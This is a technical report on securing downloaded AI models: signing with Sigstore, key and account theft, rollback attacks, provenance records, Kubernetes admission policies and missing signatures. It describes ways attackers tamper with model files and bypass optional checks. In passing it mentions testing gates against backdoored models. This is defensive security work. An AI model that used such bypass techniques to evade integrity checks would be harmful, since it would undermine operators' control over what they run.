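Researchers at Bloom Security reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a change on 2 October. An authorisation now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish, and the first successful publication ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say in its statement whether older authorisations received the same protection. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

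GitHub already gave every repository and owner a permanent number and included both numbers in its tokens, but npm didn't check them. An integrator whose provider signs through GitHub can ask the provider for these numbers and compare them with those in the certificate, if it contains them.

Model hubs have a similar weakness because they identify a model by the owner's name and the model's name. If a hub lets a newcomer register the name of a deleted account, every script that still requests the old name will fetch the newcomer's model. Requiring a signature from releases@provider.example prevents this, since the newcomer can't log in to that account. Requiring a signature from the hub account wouldn't help unless the hub retires old names permanently.

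### Signatures made by a distributor

Google and OpenSSF tried signing with hub accounts on Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets. In the prototype described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), authors upload their models as usual. Kaggle acts as the issuer and vouches for the uploader's account. It then obtains a short-lived certificate for that account, signs the files and stores the signature beside them. This may be the quickest way to get large numbers of models signed, because authors don't have to learn anything new.

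The signature ties a model to a Kaggle account, but users still depend on Kaggle to know whether the account is really Meta's, so OpenSSF overstates the benefit when it says they no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. Kaggle signs the model after the upload, so its signature can't reveal a change made during the upload. Because Kaggle both vouches for the account and makes the signature, an intruder with enough control over Kaggle could sign a model as any of its users. However, the prototype records every signature in Sigstore's public log, where a provider could notice an entry for a model it never uploaded.

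Platform signatures are already common on GitHub, which signs changes with its own key when users edit files on its website. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, examined 5.9 billion saved changes and found that this one key had signed for 30.4 million distinct authors. Of the 62.6 million authors in the data, half had only platform signatures and 0.74% had signed with a personal key. If hubs widely adopt Kaggle's design, most signed models could carry a hub's statement about the uploader but no signature from the provider.

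A distributor's signature is still worth having, provided the company relying on it records it as a distributor's. If the company uses the copy of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalog, its list of accepted signers should show NVIDIA as the distributor of Meta's model. NVIDIA's signature may be enough for a company that already runs NVIDIA's containers and has to trust NVIDIA anyway.

### When someone steals a key or an account

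The table shows what an attacker gains by controlling each part of the system. The rows on keyless signing follow Sigstore's threat model.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's bare key | Sign any model as the provider, indefinitely | Integrators delete the key once they hear of the theft |
| Key behind the provider's certificate | The same, until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it | Integrators check for revocation |
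| An authority under the integrator's root | Issue certificates in the provider's name | Integrators block the authority or use a narrower anchor |
| Provider's account | Sign anything the account may sign | The log shows the signatures; the provider recovers the account |
| The account's issuer | Sign as any account at that issuer | The log shows the signatures; integrators drop the issuer |
| Fulcio | Sign as any account at any issuer | The log shows the certificates; Sigstore revokes Fulcio's key through TUF |
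| Rekor | Make late signatures look timely, or hide valid ones | Independent monitors compare copies of the log |
| Sigstore's top-level keys | Impersonate Fulcio and Rekor | Monitors may notice, but Sigstore can't recover without those keys |

Attackers repeatedly targeted accounts and release systems in 2026. Ankura (2026) describes a campaign in May that hijacked the release pipelines of popular developer tools and published malicious updates with valid signatures. It cites a report that the affected packages included some from Mistral AI, which also trains models. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that on 4 August someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a library with about 127 million downloads a week, and that the malicious releases that followed had valid provenance.

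Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes a smaller attack on 9 September. The attacker used a maintainer's account for 105 minutes, and the working malicious release was the latest version for less than 36 minutes. The security company CloudSEK found that the attacker had used stolen access to do things the maintainer's account was allowed to do, and hadn't exploited any flaw in GitHub or npm.

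These attacks hit software packages, but a provider that signs its models from an automated pipeline runs the same risk. In the September case, a company that waited a few days before taking any new release would never have fetched the malicious one. This precaution is easy to adopt for models, since few products need a new one within the hour.

### The Sigstore flaw of December 2026

Short-lived certificates are supposed to limit the harm from a stolen login token, because a certificate obtained with the token can't be used for new signatures after ten minutes. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software-security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, disclosed a flaw that removed this limit. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key for the Ed25519 signature algorithm, and under that key one fixed signature is valid for every message. Chainguard says that neither Sigstore's acceptance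 of this key nor its handling of separate timestamps was broken by itself. Together, they let someone with a single stolen token make valid signatures indefinitely.

Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed the Go, Rust and Python versions of their software the same day. The public advisory is GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f.

The model-signing program has depended on version 4 of the Python library since its own version 1.1.0. That is reason enough to update the library, although it doesn't prove that an attacker could have exploited the flaw through a model signature. Version 1.1.1 of the program came out more than a year before the fix, so a company that froze its installation at that time would still have the old library. Pip's hash-checking mode makes this more likely because it requires a fixed version of every dependency, which the company then has to update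 by hand.

An earlier flaw in the same Python library was less serious. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1923* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that older versions sometimes trusted an unsigned time in the signature file. The entry rates the severity as low because Sigstore's other checks would still have stopped an attacker from passing off a forged signature.

### Who watches the log

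A public log reveals misuse only if someone reads it. Sigstore's *Security model* makes users responsible for this because Fulcio doesn't monitor the certificate log. The provider can do it best. If Fulcio issues a certificate for releases@provider.example at three on a Sunday morning, only the provider knows whether one of its employees was working. Monitoring can also expose a rogue insider who signs a model as if the company had released it, a case Sigstore raised when it launched the model-signing software.

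Sigstore's rekor-monitor tool searches Rekor for a given identity. According to its threat model, the tool can match identities only in log entries of type "hashedrekord". Model signatures use the DSSE envelope, which Rekor may record as another type. A provider should therefore make a test signature and see whether an alert arrives. Integrators can ask whether the provider monitors the log and how it would warn them.

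A provider that signs with a bare key or an ordinary certificate normally has no such log to watch. Someone who stole the signing key could sign an altered model, send it to a single customer and leave no public trace.

### An old release with a valid signature

In a rollback attack, a mirror serves an old, flawed release as the latest one. The signature check passes because the provider signed those files, and the integrator cannot tell from the manifest that a newer release exists.

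TUF handles this by dividing the signing among several keys, as Nesbitt explains. Offline root keys determine which other keys are valid. A "targets" key signs the list of files and their digests, and a "snapshot" key signs the current version of that list. A "timestamp" key signs a short-lived statement that the snapshot is still current. Users' software rejects any version number lower than one it has already seen, which blocks the old release. It also detects when a timestamp expires without replacement, so an attacker can't keep it on an old version by withholding updates. Only the timestamp key has to be online, and someone who steals it can't change any file.

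Sigstore uses TUF for its own keys, but IBM's and NVIDIA's instructions for verifying models include no comparable step. The company can do a simple version by hand by recording the digests of each release it approves, looking up the current version on the provider's own website, and requiring a person's approval before anyone reverts to an older one.

The timestamp on a keyless signature is also useful evidence. If the company expects a model from October and finds a signature from March, it should find out why before going further. A recent date is weaker evidence, because a provider that corrects an old model's card may re-sign the whole folder.

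### Replacing keys and algorithms

Providers also replace keys when nothing has gone wrong. A provider that uses a bare key can sign the new public key with the old private one, and integrators can check that signature with the public key they already have. This works only if nobody has stolen the old private key. Keyless signing uses a new key every time, so there is no long-term key to replace, but the provider may still switch the account it signs with. The word "Preview" in IBM's account name suggests that IBM could do so one day. An integrator should look for an announcement on the provider's own site and treat an unannounced change of signer as a failed check.

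Models already in service will still have signatures from the old key. The company can keep accepting that key for releases it has already approved, identified by digest, and refuse it for anything new.

A signature made today may also become untrustworthy within ten years because of better attacks or quantum computers, according to *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore*, by the security firm Trail of Bits. For a long time, most of Sigstore used a single combination of signature algorithm and hash function. Trail of Bits helped to add others in fixed suites, so that nobody can pair a strong signature algorithm with a weak hash function. The configuration or policy determines the suite. This avoids a flaw in some older login-token software, which let the incoming data specify its own algorithm and then accepted forged tokens that specified "none". Trail of Bits has also implemented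 LMS and ML-DSA, two algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, as groundwork for adding them later.

Trail of Bits acknowledges that supporting more algorithms adds code that can go wrong, and the December flaw involved Ed25519, not Sigstore's default. Most integrators will probably replace their models long before the signatures weaken, but a manufacturer that builds a model into a car or a medical device can't count on that. It can verify the provider's signature while the algorithm is still sound, then sign the model again with a newer algorithm and its own key.

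### When a provider reports a theft

Warnings may arrive late. When CloudSEK published its report on the September attack, 11 days after the event, neither the maintainer nor the main vulnerability databases had issued an advisory. A warning can also be false. An e-mail that urges customers to switch to a "new" key would be an easy way to plant an attacker's key. The company could respond as follows:

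1. Confirm the report through a known contact at the provider, and ask when the theft began.
2. Remove the key, certificate or account from the list of accepted signers, and stop automatic downloads of the provider's models.
3. List every model whose signature depends on it, including copies in internal storage and models that the company built from them.
4. Compare the digests with a list of genuine releases that the provider supplies by a separate route.
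5. Take any model that doesn't match out of service, and keep a copy for the investigation.
6. Obtain the new key or account details by a separate route, and verify the releases that the provider signs again.

Step 4 is easier with keyless signatures because the log's timestamps show which signatures date from before the theft. The company can keep those models in service and concentrate on the ones signed while the attacker had access. Sigstore can likewise use TUF to mark one of its own keys as compromised from a certain time, and legitimate signatures from before that time stay valid.

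A signature made with a bare key has no independent date, so someone who steals the key can make a signature today that looks a year old. After a theft, the company has to rely on its own records of the digests it verified beforehand. If it kept none, it should treat every model signed with that key as suspect until the provider confirms the digests.

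## Reading provenance metadata and setting an admission policy

Once the company in the running example has checked the files and accepted the signer, it knows who released the model. It still doesn't know which parent model the weights came from, what data they were trained on, or whether the model's licence allows commercial use. It can find this information in several kinds of record, each with a different author and purpose.

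| Record | Question it answers | Usual author |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA build provenance | Which system produced these files, and from what inputs? | The build platform |
| Bill of materials (CycloneDX or SPDX) | What does the model consist of, who supplied it, and under which licence? | The provider, a distributor or the integrator's own tools |
| Model card | What is the model for, and how well does it perform? | The provider |
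| Lifecycle attestation (IETF draft) | Which data, weights and conversion led to this file? | The provider, at each stage |

### Build provenance

SLSA began as a framework for ordinary software, and Google (2023) proposed using it for models too. Under SLSA, a build platform runs a process, then signs a record of the output's digest, the build type, the user's parameters, and the inputs.

SLSA's *Build* describes how to check a provenance record. The verifier starts with a list of the build platforms it trusts and how far it trusts each one. It checks the record's signature, compares the digest in the record with the digest of the file, and looks up the platform on its list. It then compares the source repository, build type and parameters with the values it expects, and should reject any parameter it doesn't recognise. Checking the build's dependencies is optional.

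SLSA doesn't require the list of dependencies to be complete. This matters more for models than for ordinary software, because a model's training data and parent model would probably go in that list. According to a comment in the programming library *package v1*, the builder's identity implies that the build inputs are accurate and complete. An integrator who accepts a build platform therefore also accepts whatever it recorded, and should find out what the platform is guaranteed to record.

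SLSA grades builds by how well the platform protects them. At Build Level 2, verification reveals changes made after the build. Level 3 adds protection against outsiders who break into the build process or steal the key that signs the provenance, but not against a malicious insider at the platform.

The integrator also needs expected values to compare with the record. For open-source software, these can come from the public source repository, but many model providers don't publish their training code. SLSA suggests asking vendors for evidence behind their claims or making SLSA a condition of the contract. The integrator can also accept the first release as it stands and investigate any differences in later ones. If version 1.0 came from the provider's training cluster and version 1.1 from an unknown platform, the integrator should ask why before upgrading.

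### Bills of materials

A bill of materials (BOM) is an inventory of a product's components. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX treats a machine-learning model as a type of component, and can record each component's manufacturer, licence, pedigree (what it derives from) and provenance. CoSAI points out that SPDX is an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, but the standardised edition predates SPDX 3.0, which added profiles for AI models and datasets.

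The sample record in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes a text-to-speech model. It refers to the training data, gives the architecture, and lists a parent called "base-phoneme-model", version 0.9.0, with links to the parent's own records. The parent's entry has no digest, so integrators couldn't tell from it if someone later published different weights under the same name and version. They should ask for the digest as well.

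Some fields are easy to misread. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* has one licence field for the BOM document and others for the components. A script that reads the wrong one could approve a model based on the document's licence instead of the model's. The "supplier" may also be a distributor or repackager rather than the organisation that trained the model.

A BOM may not come from the model's provider. According to JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog*, the company's product collects whatever metadata it finds at the model's source, lets authorised users edit some of the fields, and exports the result as CycloneDX 1.7 or SPDX 3.0. This is useful for keeping an inventory, but if the tool copied the licence from the model card, checking the BOM against the card doesn't verify the licence.

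### Model cards and the versions they describe

A model card is usually prose for human readers. CycloneDX also has a structured model card, and the documentation of SBoM, a software library for the format, recommends including one for every model component. Software could then read the benchmark score of 71 in the running example from a field and compare it with a threshold.

If the provider's signature doesn't cover the model card, anyone with write access to the hub page could change a benchmark score or change the licence from "research use only" to "Apache 2.0". The company would then have no proof that the provider offered the Apache licence.

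A signed model card can still describe the wrong version of the model. Suppose the provider retrains the model for version 1.1, leaves the old card in the folder and signs everything together. The signature correctly shows that the provider released these files as a set, but the card's score of 71 was measured on version 1.0. The same problem arises if someone quantizes the model and copies the original card.

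Digests prevent this kind of mix-up. A test report can give the digest of the weights the tester ran, and the integrator can compare it with the digest of its own copy. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that this also stops anyone from transferring genuine claims to a different file with the same name or tag.

A model has many files, so CoSAI suggests computing a single root digest for the whole set, which other records can reference. Everyone has to compute it the same way, or correct records will appear to conflict.

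### The IETF draft

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to the model's individual outputs. Each record contains the hash of the previous one. For a downloaded model, the relevant records are those for the training data, the weights and, if someone has quantized the model, the conversion. The other records cover deployment and outputs.

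The provider hashes every training document and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, the same structure Sentry uses for weights. It publishes only the final digest. It can later prove to an auditor that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the other documents.

The tree offers no similar way to prove that a document was absent, which a claim such as "we trained only on licensed text" would require. The provider could hand over the full list of hashes, but searching it for the document's hash would miss a copy with one changed comma. In Sharif's sample record, the statement that all the data is licensed is a field set to "true", so it rests entirely on the provider's word. The weights record contains the hash of the training-data record, but this shows only that the provider linked the two, and the provider could have trained on something else.

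The draft also bases the digest of the weights on the tensors (the arrays of numbers inside the files), taken in a "canonical order" that it doesn't define. An integrator can't compare this digest directly with those in an OMS manifest, because those cover whole files.

Sharif submitted the draft as an individual, and the Internet Engineering Task Force hasn't endorsed it. The draft's stated expiry date was 2 October 2026. Integrators can use it as a list of questions for providers, but shouldn't expect to receive records in this format.

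### One record, entry by entry

Suppose the provider sends version 1.1 with the following record as a signed attestation. The record is invented, but most of its entries correspond to CycloneDX fields.

```
signer    releases@provider.example, issuer Google
signed    12 October 2026
subject   weights-1.safetensors   sha256 9f2c...
          weights-2.safetensors   sha256 41ab...
parent    example-base 0.9
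data      contracts-2025
process   fine-tuning, code at commit 7d1e...
test      benchmark score 71
licence   Apache-2.0
```

The company can test some of these entries fully and others only in part.

| Entry | What the company can test | What rests on the provider's word |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Account and issuer match the accepted pair | An authorised employee used the account |
| Subject | Digests match the files on disk | Nothing |
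| Parent | The parent exists and has a compatible design | The weights come from this parent and no other |
| Data | A dataset of that name exists, with a suitable licence | Training used this dataset and nothing else |
| Process | The commit exists and contains a plausible recipe | The provider ran this code to make these weights |
| Test result | A new run gives about the same score | The test questions weren't in the training data |
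| Licence | It is on the company's list and fits the parent's licence | The provider holds the rights it grants |
| Date | The transparency log agrees | When the training took place |

The company first checks the signer and the digests, because the other entries matter only if a party it accepts made them about these files. Both checks succeed, but the subject field lists only the weights, so the company still needs the OMS manifest to check the tokenizer and configuration file.

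Because the metadata lists example-base 0.9 as the parent model, the company then checks that model's licence and finds that it forbids commercial use. This conflicts with the Apache licence on version 1.1. The provider may have a separate agreement with the parent's owner, so the company asks to see it.

The dataset isn't public, so the company can only ask the provider to describe it in writing. It can read the training code if the provider shares it, but repeating the training would probably cost too much. Hardware that attests to a training run could eventually provide better evidence.

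When the company reruns the benchmark, it gets 58. It should first ask for the provider's test settings, since a different prompt or scoring script can change the result. If the settings match and the score is still 58, the record is wrong.

The log shows that the provider signed the record on 12 October, but the OMS signature on the folder dates from 20 October. The digests of the weights match, so the weights haven't changed, and the later date is probably due to an edit to the card.

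### Does it matter that signed metadata can be false?

One objection to collecting these records is that a dishonest provider can sign whatever it likes. Kainan and Hershman add that the signed envelope reveals any edit to a record but can't stop someone from deleting the whole record. A provider with five test reports could publish only the best one. SLSA doesn't help much either, since its documentation says it doesn't address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software.

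CoSAI replies that a signer who makes a false claim loses trust. The example partly supports this, because the company can confront the provider with the signed score and the conflict between the two licences, then refuse the model or demand a correction.

But this works only if someone can discover the falsehood and the signer has something to lose. A large company with many customers has a reputation to protect, while someone who opened an account last week can abandon it. The claim about the training data may never be tested unless an employee speaks out or a court orders disclosure. CoSAI says consumers can identify whether a model "has been trained on a specific dataset" if the attestation contains that information, but they can identify only what the provider claims.

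Cross-checking works best with independent sources, such as the parent's own licence, the transparency log, or a test by someone the provider didn't pay. *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Anthonysamy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format in which system providers declare how outside evaluators can verify their security and privacy controls. A similar declaration for models would show integrators which claims nobody outside the provider can check. On balance, the records are worth having, but an integrator should give the data entry far less weight than the digest, even though one signature covers both.

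### What the EU AI Act requires

The law may also require providers to give integrators some documentation. Article 53 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give information to companies that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. The information must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own obligations under the Act. This requirement has applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

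Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable-use policy
- the release date, distribution methods and licence
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the software, hardware and instructions needed to integrate the model
- information about the training, testing and validation data, where applicable, including its type, its provenance and how the provider curated it

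This overlaps with a good bill of materials, but the annex doesn't mention parent models or benchmark scores. It doesn't require a signature or a digest either, so a provider could comply with an unsigned PDF. The company can ask for both in its contract. Article 53 also lets providers protect trade secrets, which may limit how much they reveal about their data.

Many of the models in this report may fall outside the duty. Article 53 exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, so publishing the weights under a restrictive licence isn't enough. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Even exempt providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training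 content, so an integrator that uses an exempt model can look for the summary but has no right under this article to the rest of the list.

Sharif's draft maps its records to several articles of the Act but not to Article 53, which is the most relevant one for integrators.

### From records to an automatic decision

How much of this an integrator can automate depends on what its suppliers provide. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity:

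1. **Basic artifact integrity.** A signature ties the model's contents to its creator's identity. The OMS signatures from IBM and NVIDIA belong here.
2. **Signature chaining and lineage.** Signatures also connect the model to its parents and other dependencies. At this level, the record for version 1.1 would include a verifiable link to example-base 0.9.
3. **Structured attestations, provenance and policy integration.** Signed records describe the model's development, properties and compliance in a form that software can compare with a policy.

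CoSAI expects most organisations to deal with suppliers at different levels, so software built for level 3 must be able to fall back to a plain signature check and keep whatever assurance that provides.

Tan and colleagues propose a "promotion gate" that an artifact must pass before it enters a training, fine-tuning or deployment environment. The gate takes the artifact and two sets of claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), hardware and the run itself. Release claims cover the artifact's digest, file format, embedded code, scan results, tests and the permissions it needs. The provider would sign the training claims as in-toto attestations and supply the release claims as a CycloneDX bill of materials.

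Some of the training claims contain only hashes of the settings. The integrator can't learn the settings from the hashes, but if the provider discloses them later, the integrator can check that they match the ones the provider originally hashed.

The gate first checks the format and enforces safe loading. It then verifies any signatures and attestations, scans the files for malicious code and, if the organisation has suitable tools, checks how the model behaves in a sandbox. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and writes an audit record. It quarantines artifacts that lack sufficient evidence.

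Tan and colleagues work through one case, a checkpoint with no signer identity in a format that can run code during loading. The gate quarantines it and lists remedies, such as repackaging it in a safe format or supplying a signature. If a sandbox run then shows unexpected network connections or new processes, the gate blocks the checkpoint. The paper doesn't define exactly where quarantine ends and blocking begins, so each organisation has to decide. A stricter policy could reject the format immediately, and CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example.

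Tan and colleagues' position paper reports no experiments. They plan to test the gate against a malicious software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on this measure, so the planned count of false alarms on clean models is just as important. They acknowledge that scans can't fully detect subtle backdoors and that provenance checks depend on how many providers supply the records.

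### Enforcing the policy in a cluster

Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a group of machines and starts them in units called pods. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on, the model validation operator, that verifies a model's signature before the pod using it can start.

An administrator first creates a rule that lists the locations of the model and its signature, the accepted account and the issuer. The developer labels each pod that uses the model. When someone creates a labelled pod, the operator adds a container that runs the model-signing program and has to finish before the main container starts. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

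Sigstore described the operator as alpha software when its version number was 1.0.1, and the design left several gaps:

- It ignores pods without the label, so a developer who forgets it gets no check. Adding the label to a running pod has no effect until someone creates the pod again.
- It supported only one rule per namespace (a named subdivision of the cluster), which is awkward for a team that uses models from two providers.
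- It checks the signature and signer but doesn't read the licence or any other metadata.
- It checks once, before the main container starts. Sigstore's example doesn't make the model's storage read-only, so the files could still change afterwards.

A second tool can close the first gap. The DevConf.CZ talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026) combined the operator with Kyverno, a policy engine for Kubernetes, to block workloads that refer to unsigned models. Kyverno needs careful configuration too. The first threat in CNCF's *Kyverno End User Threat Model Report 2026* (2026) is the setting `failurePolicy: Ignore`, which makes the cluster admit pods when the policy engine fails to respond, so an attacker could bypass every rule by crashing the engine. Setting `failurePolicy` to `Fail` avoids this, but new pods then can't start while the engine is down.

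Kyverno also has a ready-made policy, *Verify CycloneDX SBOM (Keyless)*, that requires a container image to have a bill of materials (BOM) signed by the expected party. The policy doesn't evaluate what the BOM contains.

Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, went further in a demonstration on a cluster with no connection to the outside. His policy has four requirements for a model stored as a container image:

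1. The image comes from the internal registry, and the pod refers to it by digest.
2. The image has a signature from the site's own key.
3. It has a bill of materials signed with the same key.
4. The bill of materials declares an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence for the model.

The cluster refused a model with a valid signature from the trusted key, because the model's bill of materials declared version 3 of the GPL. Mikhalev reruns the test every day with seven pods, one that should start and six that each break a rule. In the run he cites, from 18 October 2026, each of the six failed for the intended reason. He reports these results himself, but he has published the code.

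In the code Mikhalev shows, the licence rule requires only that one model component in the BOM have an accepted licence. A BOM that listed an MIT-licensed model and, as a second model component, its GPL-licensed parent would pass. The rule also checks only models that a pod mounts as container images, so a model on an ordinary shared drive would need a separate rule.

The site signs both the model and the BOM with its own key, so the cluster relies on whoever at the site filled in the licence field. If that person copied the wrong licence from a model card, the cluster would enforce it. The arrangement is still sensible because staff can check the provider's records once, resolve any contradictions, and sign a record in the form the cluster requires.

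### A sample policy for two environments

The company could write its admission policy as follows. The experiment environment has no client data and no internet access, while the production environment processes law firms' contracts. The numbers are only starting points.

| Rule | Experiment | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | An accepted provider or distributor | An exact account and issuer, key or certificate on the production list |
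| Integrity check | After download | After download and before every load, from read-only storage |
| File format | No format that can run code during loading | The same, and no code fetched at load time |
| Licence | Allows evaluation | On the approved list, for the model and every declared parent |
| Parent and data | Record what the provider declares | Parent identified by digest; a lawyer reviews the data statement |
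| Test results | None required | The company's own run within two points of the card, plus tests on sample contracts |
| Age of release | No minimum | Seven days, unless it fixes a security flaw |
| Missing or conflicting evidence | Quarantine; the team leader may allow 30 days' use | Refuse; a named manager may approve a written exception with an end date |
| Records to keep | Source, digest and signer | The same, plus the BOM, test output, approver and review date |

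The format rule is almost the same in both columns because malicious code can do damage even on a test machine. The other rules are looser for experiments because a wrong licence or a poor benchmark score does little harm until the company builds a product on the model. A model that moves to production must pass the full production check, however long the team has used it.

Software can enforce the rules on signers, digests, formats and ages, and can check a licence identifier against a list, but a person has to read the provider's description of its training data. Kainan and Hershman make the same distinction for policy engines, which can compare fields but can't reliably judge requirements written in prose.

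The company should also test the policy regularly, as Mikhalev does. It can keep a small set of models the policy should reject, such as one with an altered weight file, one signed by an unknown party and one with a forbidden licence, and try to deploy them every night. If one starts, or the cluster rejects it for the wrong reason, someone has to fix the policy.

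## What to do when the signature or metadata is missing

The sample policy has one row for missing evidence. But a signature may be missing because the provider never made one or because an attacker deleted it, and the company should react very differently to the two. It needs to tell six cases apart:

- The provider never signs its models.
- The provider signs, but this copy has no signature.
- The signature covers only some of the files.
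- The signature is there, but verification fails.
- The signature is valid, but nothing records where the model came from.
- A provenance record exists, but nobody signed it.

### How much is missing

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories copied from Hugging Face in August 2022. Hugging Face also lets an organisation prove that it controls a web domain. Of 6,243 organisations, 199 had done so, and only two of those had a repository with signed commits.

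*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) counted signed commits in Hugging Face repositories with at least five commits. About 1,240 of the 2.02 million commits from 2023 were signed, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of those as valid. The researchers couldn't find out what was wrong with the rest because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys and declined to share them.

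Provenance metadata is more common than signatures. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the metadata of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models listed a base model or training datasets.

| What the researchers counted | Sample | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories with signed commits | 63,182 repositories | August 2022 | 0.21% |
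| Signed commits | 2.02 million commits | 2023 | 0.06% |
| Commits with a valid signature | 2.02 million commits | 2023 | 0.015% |
| Models that name a base model | 1,922,385 models | August 2025 | 29.6% |
| Models that name training datasets | 1,922,385 models | August 2025 | 7.1% |

The base-model figure is less bad than it looks, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to list. That doesn't apply to the dataset figure, since every foundation model is trained on data.

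The signing figures are now mainly of historical interest. They cover Git commits from before the release of OMS, so they leave out the signatures that IBM and NVIDIA publish today. They also count every model equally, whether it is a student's abandoned experiment or has a million users. The share of signed models may well be higher among those that companies use.

Schorlemmer's team also looked at why people sign. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, has required signatures since 2005, and 97.1% of its files from 2023 had one. PyPI, Docker Hub and Hugging Face had no such rule, and none exceeded 1%. Well-known attacks, including the one on SolarWinds in 2020, had no measurable effect on signing. Integrators will therefore probably keep receiving unsigned models until the hubs require signatures. NVIDIA may soon be able to impose such a rule on Hugging Face, which it expects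 to acquire, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

### Why an optional check protects nobody

With so many unsigned models around, a company might decide to verify signatures where they exist and load everything else anyway. Its download script would work like this:

```
if model.sig exists:
    verify the model, and stop if verification fails
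load the model
```

Suppose an attacker controls the mirror from which the company downloads the example model. If the attacker alters a weight file but leaves `model.sig` in place, verification fails and the script stops. If the attacker also deletes `model.sig`, the script skips the check and loads the altered weights. The script still catches damaged downloads, but the attacker can bypass it without stealing a key or account.

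Nothing in the download can settle whether a signature ought to be there, because the attacker controls all of it. The company therefore needs its own record of which providers sign, stored where a distributor can't change it. Using the providers from earlier sections and an invented university lab, the record might begin like this:

| Provider | Distributor | Signs since | Expected signer |
|---|---|---|---|
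| Provider of the example model | Hugging Face | Version 1.0 | releases@provider.example, issuer Google |
| IBM | Hugging Face | Granite 4.0 | IBM's Granite account, issuer IBM |
| NVIDIA | NGC | March 2025 | NVIDIA's certificate, from the saved copy |
| University lab | Hugging Face | Never | None |

The script looks up the model in this record before it opens the download. If the record lists a signer, a missing signature stops the process just as a failed check does. The lookup has to use the provider and version the company requested. If it used the name in the downloaded model card, an attacker could change that name to the university lab's and avoid the check.

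The distributor column is necessary because a provider may sign its models in one place and not in another. NVIDIA's promise to sign covers its NGC catalog, so an unsigned copy of an NVIDIA model elsewhere isn't suspicious in itself, but a company that finds one should fetch the NGC copy instead. Recording the starting version prevents false alarms about releases from before the provider began signing.

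Before the first download, the company should use the provider's own website to record whether the provider signs its models. If it based the entry on the downloaded copy, an attacker who had removed the signature from that copy would make the provider look like one that never signs. Changing an entry from "signs" to "never signs" should require a second person's approval, because the change turns off the signature check.

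When a signature is missing, the company should ask the provider about its signing policy rather than infer it from past releases. Schorlemmer's team found that on registries without a signing rule, a package with one signed release was about 40 times as likely as usual to have later releases signed. But only 1.2% of PyPI's files had signatures over the whole study period, and 40 times that is only about half. A provider that signed earlier versions may have forgotten to sign its latest one.

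### What each case calls for

**The provider never signs.** An unsigned model from a respected lab may be genuine. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a provider never signs. Schorlemmer and colleagues point out that a missing key looks the same whether the signer never created it, forgot to publish it, or put it somewhere users don't look. If the company e-mails the provider, it may therefore find a signature it had overlooked. If there is none, the company has to use the weaker fallbacks below.

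If the provider signs its models but this copy has no signature, the company should treat this as a failed check. The cause may be innocent, such as a mirror that copied only the weight files or a download tool that skipped file types it didn't recognise. Because an OMS signature is a separate file, the company can fetch the one for the same release from the provider's official page and check the files it already has, without downloading several gigabytes again. Files that pass are genuine, and the missing signature was harmless. If the check fails, the company should not use the files, but should keep a copy as evidence and tell whoever runs the mirror.

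**The signature covers only some files.** The company should treat every file outside the manifest as unsigned and decide what to do based on the file's function. It can delete an extra set of weights that the model doesn't need. It can read a short configuration file line by line, or compare an unlisted tokenizer with the parent model's. It should properly review any Python script that runs during loading, or reject it. If the unlisted file is the model card, the weights are still safe to load, but the company can't rely on the card's licence or test scores.

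A signed commit on a model hub may identify someone who never looked at the weights. For example, one person may upload the weights in an unsigned commit, and a colleague may later correct the model card in a signed one.

If verification fails, the company must not load the model or treat it as unsigned. If it treated the model as unsigned, an attacker could get past an optional signature check by damaging the signature, just as they could by deleting it.

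Most failures probably have innocent causes. On Maven Central and PyPI in 2023, more than 99% of signing failures involved public keys that were expired, missing, revoked or otherwise bad. Keyless signatures avoid many of these key problems, so when one fails, the more likely cause is a wrong signer setting, an incomplete download or a changed file. The company should confirm the expected signer and the version, then download the model again into an empty folder. If the new copy also fails, it should contact the provider. Fixing the innocent causes is worthwhile because staff who see many false alarms may learn to override them.

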